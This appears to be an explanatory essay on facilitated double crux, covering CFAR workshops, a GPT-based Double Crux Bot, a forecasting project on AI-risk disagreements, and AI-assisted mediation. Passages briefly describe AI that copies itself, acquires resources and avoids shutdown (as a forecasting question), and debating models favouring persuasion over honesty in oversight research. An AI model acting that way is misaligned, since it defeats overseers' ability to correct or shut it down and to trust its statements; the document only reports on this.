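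In September 2025, after about five years of hibernation, CFAR announced two pilot workshops. Double crux is among the classes it has kept, according to *More details on CFAR's new workshops*. Tyre's posts from 2019 and 2020 still seem to be the main written guide to facilitation.

### Giving the job to a language model

Skilled facilitators are hard to find, and in January 2024 a team from a residency run by the organisation Epistea released a chatbot (*Announcing the Double Crux Bot*) to do the job. Two people on Slack or Discord typed a command with their names, and a GPT model led them through an algorithm that drew heavily on Tyre's four moves. Tyre advised the team.

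In their example, two colleagues disagree about whether their organisation should have a code of conduct. One thinks it could backfire without good enforcement, and the other thinks it would improve the culture even without any. The team suggests that the double crux might be whether such codes need enforcement. This is a reasonable start, but it is a double crux only if both colleagues expect enforcement to be poor. If the supporter came to think codes need enforcement but expected the organisation to provide it, she would still want the code. A good facilitator would ask both colleagues how well they expect the code to be enforced before announcing a double crux.

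The team recommended the bot for practical decisions, such as where to hold an event or what goals an organisation should set for the next year. They thought it less useful for conflicting interests, personal ethics, and deeply technical or highly abstract topics, which would rule out many disagreements between alignment researchers. One early user also found that waiting for its replies slowed the conversation.

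The team shut down the hosted version in May 2025 and no longer maintains the bot, though the code is still public. Language models have improved a lot since the bot came out, so a new version might well handle technical subjects better. It would still have to notice when someone like Gooen felt cornered, from typed messages alone.

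## How well it has worked

There is very little direct evidence on how well facilitated double crux works. Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing pairs who had a facilitator with pairs who didn't. Most of what outsiders know about Tyre's results comes from Tyre, his colleagues and people who have heard good reports.

The best-known example is a three-day conversation between Eric Drexler and Scott Garrabrant, some time before April 2019. Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks advanced AI could take the form of many specialised services. Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), works on the theory of single agents. Tyre facilitated with Eliana Lorch, Anna Salamon and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report that he had heard "very good things"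 about the conversation. Tyre says that both men found his facilitation helpful. But nobody involved appears to have published what the two disagreed about, whether they found a double crux, or whether either changed his mind. With four facilitators, it would also be hard to credit any one person's method.

Habryka mentioned the conversation while explaining why the fund was giving Tyre $30,000. The grant was for Tyre's projects in general, and facilitation was one of five kinds of work that Habryka praised; others included a study of birth order among mathematicians. So the grant mostly shows that a funder trusted Tyre's judgement. In the same round, the fund gave CFAR $150,000, and Habryka credited its workshops with spreading double crux and improving how people around him evaluate ideas. He disclosed that he was technically a CFAR employee at the time, so he was well informed about the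 work but not independent.

Other alignment researchers have argued at length in public. In 2021, MIRI released transcripts that included a discussion between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, which Nate Soares moderated. The AI company Conjecture organised a similar series in 2022. Readers seem to have learned more from these discussions than the participants did. Soares was also Yudkowsky's colleague, so he wasn't the kind of neutral facilitator Tyre has in mind.

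### CFAR's informal tests

Tyre recalls that most complete resolutions were between CFAR staff. This could mean that the technique works well for people who have practised it, or that disagreements are easier to resolve between colleagues with the same training and many of the same assumptions. Either way, it is little evidence of how well the technique would work for two researchers from rival schools.

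The workshop comparison that Sabien described to Lewis, in which the double crux group did better, is a little more informative. But the groups differed in their teachers as well as in operationalizing, since Tyre and another instructor, Lauren Lee, taught the double crux half. Sabien gave no numbers and didn't explain who judged the conversations. He was also comparing two lessons, so the result is evidence about the technique, not about whether a facilitator helps.

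Sabien said he would value the technique highly if people could find double cruxes in 40 to 70% of disagreements, and would lean towards dropping it if the figure were only 10 to 25%. CFAR's figure of about half is within the higher range. However, it comes from participants' own reports of a workshop exercise, and by that measure even the unhelpful double crux about advertising would count as a success.

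Lewis thought that self-reports like these were weak evidence even if everyone was sincere. Participants had paid for the workshop and travelled to it, so they wouldn't want to think it had been a waste. They might also have enjoyed the company and given the techniques some of the credit. The instructors were assessing techniques that they had helped to invent and that CFAR relied on for income. Lewis compared this to complementary medicine, which has many satisfied customers even though the treatments often don't work. The comparison is harsh, but much of CFAR's own teaching is about how easily sincere people fool themselves.

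Sabien had offered to double crux with any critic and publish the result, and said that nobody had accepted. Lewis declined too. He reasoned that if many satisfied users hadn't persuaded him, one more shouldn't, even if that user was himself. His reasoning is consistent, but a public record would at least have let other people judge for themselves.

He also pointed out that two people can agree and still end up further from the truth. Suppose they settle on a crux that the best-informed people would consider a minor point. If they resolve it, they will both be more confident in the conclusion, for a poor reason. So even many resolved disagreements wouldn't show that the technique makes people's beliefs more accurate.

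### A moderated search for cruxes on AI risk

The closest thing to a measured test comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022, it ran a tournament where specialists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) discussed threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers suspected that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other enough or hadn't understood the arguments.

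The institute therefore tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more help. This was the project whose best crux was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. The eleven worried participants were mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

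Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views, then looked for possible cruxes, usually with a moderator who steered the discussion and asked follow-up questions. Moderators also started threads on an online forum and stepped in when exchanges became combative. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The staff turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and four into questions worth about an hour each.

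These were the two groups' estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, but the reasons people gave make this weaker evidence of progress. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited what looks like a lesson from the discussions, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typo.

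The participants did much better at understanding each other. In a final survey, they listed the best three arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. For example, both groups said that the sceptics' case rested on how many things would have to go wrong and how hard it is to kill everyone. But Rosenberg and colleagues judged the match themselves. They didn't ask participants whether the other group had understood them, and some participants volunteered that it hadn't. Someone can also list three arguments correctly and still find them absurd, and Tyre hopes for more than that.

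The project also showed more precisely where the two groups disagreed. In a survey about the longer term, which one participant had suggested, both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group). The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. They differed mainly over timing. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Anyone who had seen only the risk estimates for 2100 might have thought that the sceptics considered AI harmless.

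It isn't clear that mapping the disagreement required eight weeks of conversation. *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes an algorithm that extracts and compares arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. It suggests that people disagree mainly about causes and predictions and much less about morals. It also claims that a bystander can use this method to get much of the same map without involving the people who disagree. That may be right for the broad outline, but a bystander working from transcripts can't ask the speakers whether a summary is fair or what would change their minds.

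### What closing 5% of the gap means

Rosenberg and colleagues explain their measure using a sceptic and a worried participant, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. The question was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

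| | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The two will be about 30.3 points apart if the answer is yes and about 19.2 if it is no. To weight these gaps, Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of the pair's odds, which gives a 22% chance of yes. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or roughly 21.7 points, about one point less than before. The researchers measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which makes the reduction slightly larger, at 5.35%.

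A yes answer would push Blake and Yael further apart. All of the expected narrowing comes from the more likely answer, no, which would lead Yael to relax a little. Blake would barely move either way. The question is a consideration for Yael, but it isn't really a crux for either of them.

For comparison, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a hypothetical pair who put the risk of extinction at 1% and 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, but the first gives such growth a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. Learning whether that growth happens would remove about 99% of their disagreement, which makes it a strong double crux. None of the real questions came close to that for the typical pair.

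That is partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently think there is more than a 10% chance they will ever raise it to 1%, so a measure based on expected movement will always make sceptics look hard to move. Asking whether a claim is a crux avoids this, because the answer doesn't depend on how likely you think the claim is. The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if METR found the dangerous abilities, but thought there was only a 1% chance of that. This barely affects the 5% figure, but a facilitator would probably be very interested in it. A sceptic at 1% would still be a long way from the worried group, though.

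One question, whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would halve their estimates by 2030, would have made the typical disagreement about 10% wider. Such a change would greatly reassure the worried group but wouldn't move the median sceptic at all. For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

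The forecasts also suggest that people may not know what would change their minds, which is a problem for any method that relies on asking them. The worried participants often said that particular policies would make little difference to their estimates, but several lowered them when governments started to pay attention. They also estimated what the risk would be if AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. Their median answer was 37% after ten minutes' thought, but 17% after about an hour, which was below their starting estimate. People's first answers about whether something is a crux may therefore be unreliable, which seems a good reason for facilitators to take as long over the question as Tyre does.

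Most of the questions won't have answers until 2030, and some of those answers will be arguable. For example, an AI system might avoid being shut down by renting space from several cloud providers, or by breaking into secure computing centres, which is far harder. One sceptic objected that AI might only barely meet METR's criteria. The earlier tournament offers a small early check. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The experts were closer, but that doesn't show they are right about extinction.

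### How far this tests Tyre's method

The moderators held about 35 one-hour calls, or a little over three hours per participant, which is less than one of Tyre's sessions. Participants spent the rest of the long project reading, forecasting and writing on the forum.

The moderators also needed public events that would mostly happen or not by 2030, whereas Tyre will follow a chain of reasons to any topic. Many of the participants' disagreements stemmed from how much they trusted theoretical arguments with several steps. Tyre would probably have worked on that disagreement next, perhaps by asking each person for cases where such arguments had succeeded or failed. The project's staff noted this difference in trust but didn't explore it in detail.

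There was also no comparison group, and only a few calls had no moderator, so we can't tell whether the moderators helped. The result is a reason to doubt that a few hours of moderated conversation will bring people this far apart into agreement, but it is much weaker evidence about what three days would do. Rosenberg and colleagues wonder whether a future project would succeed with fewer participants who work well together, meet in person and have researchers to help them. Apart from the research help, that sounds a lot like the conversation between Drexler and Garrabrant.

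### Rival scientists

Scientists who collaborate with their rivals have an advantage over the forecasters because they can run an experiment instead of waiting until 2030. Isch, Tetlock and Clark contacted 87 people from 18 of these collaborations for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, and 29 replied. The respondents rarely abandoned their original theory, but they often came away with a more nuanced understanding of the problem. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Another discovered that a choice in their own analysis had partly caused the conflict with the rival model.

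The replies are probably too positive, since everyone who took part had finished or nearly finished a collaboration, and people whose projects collapsed didn't respond. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, though conflicts were usually minor, and a few said a third person had helped. One said the choice of mediator had made the experience friendly and easier than usual. Another team avoided arguments over the analysis by leaving it to a neutral co-author. This is encouraging for Tyre's general idea, but the evidence is only a couple of anecdotes.

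In 2026, two camps of researchers who disagreed about how people judge the number of minority faces in a display gave some of the third person's work to language models. The models extracted and organized each camp's claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments, which the researchers then refined and ran. Participants overestimated the share of minority faces, especially when those faces also belonged to a minority in the participants' own community. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer together in their confidence about the main hypotheses. The models did something like the early part of a facilitator's job, but new data brought the camps together, and the researchers didn't compare the process with a collaboration that didn't use AI.

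Language models have also done better than novice human mediators in studies of emotional disputes, and novices got better results the more their behaviour resembled a model's. The researchers cautioned that this doesn't yet prove that models can mediate between people. Doing better than novices is also weak evidence that a model could match someone with Tyre's experience.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to disagreements between AI models. Some researchers want models to debate each other so that a judge can supervise them, but a debating model has an incentive to be persuasive even when that conflicts with honesty. Jiang and colleagues would have the models look for the truth together instead. Success would help people supervise AI, but it wouldn't tell us much about facilitating human conversations,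 where so much of the time is taken up by people getting upset or defensive.
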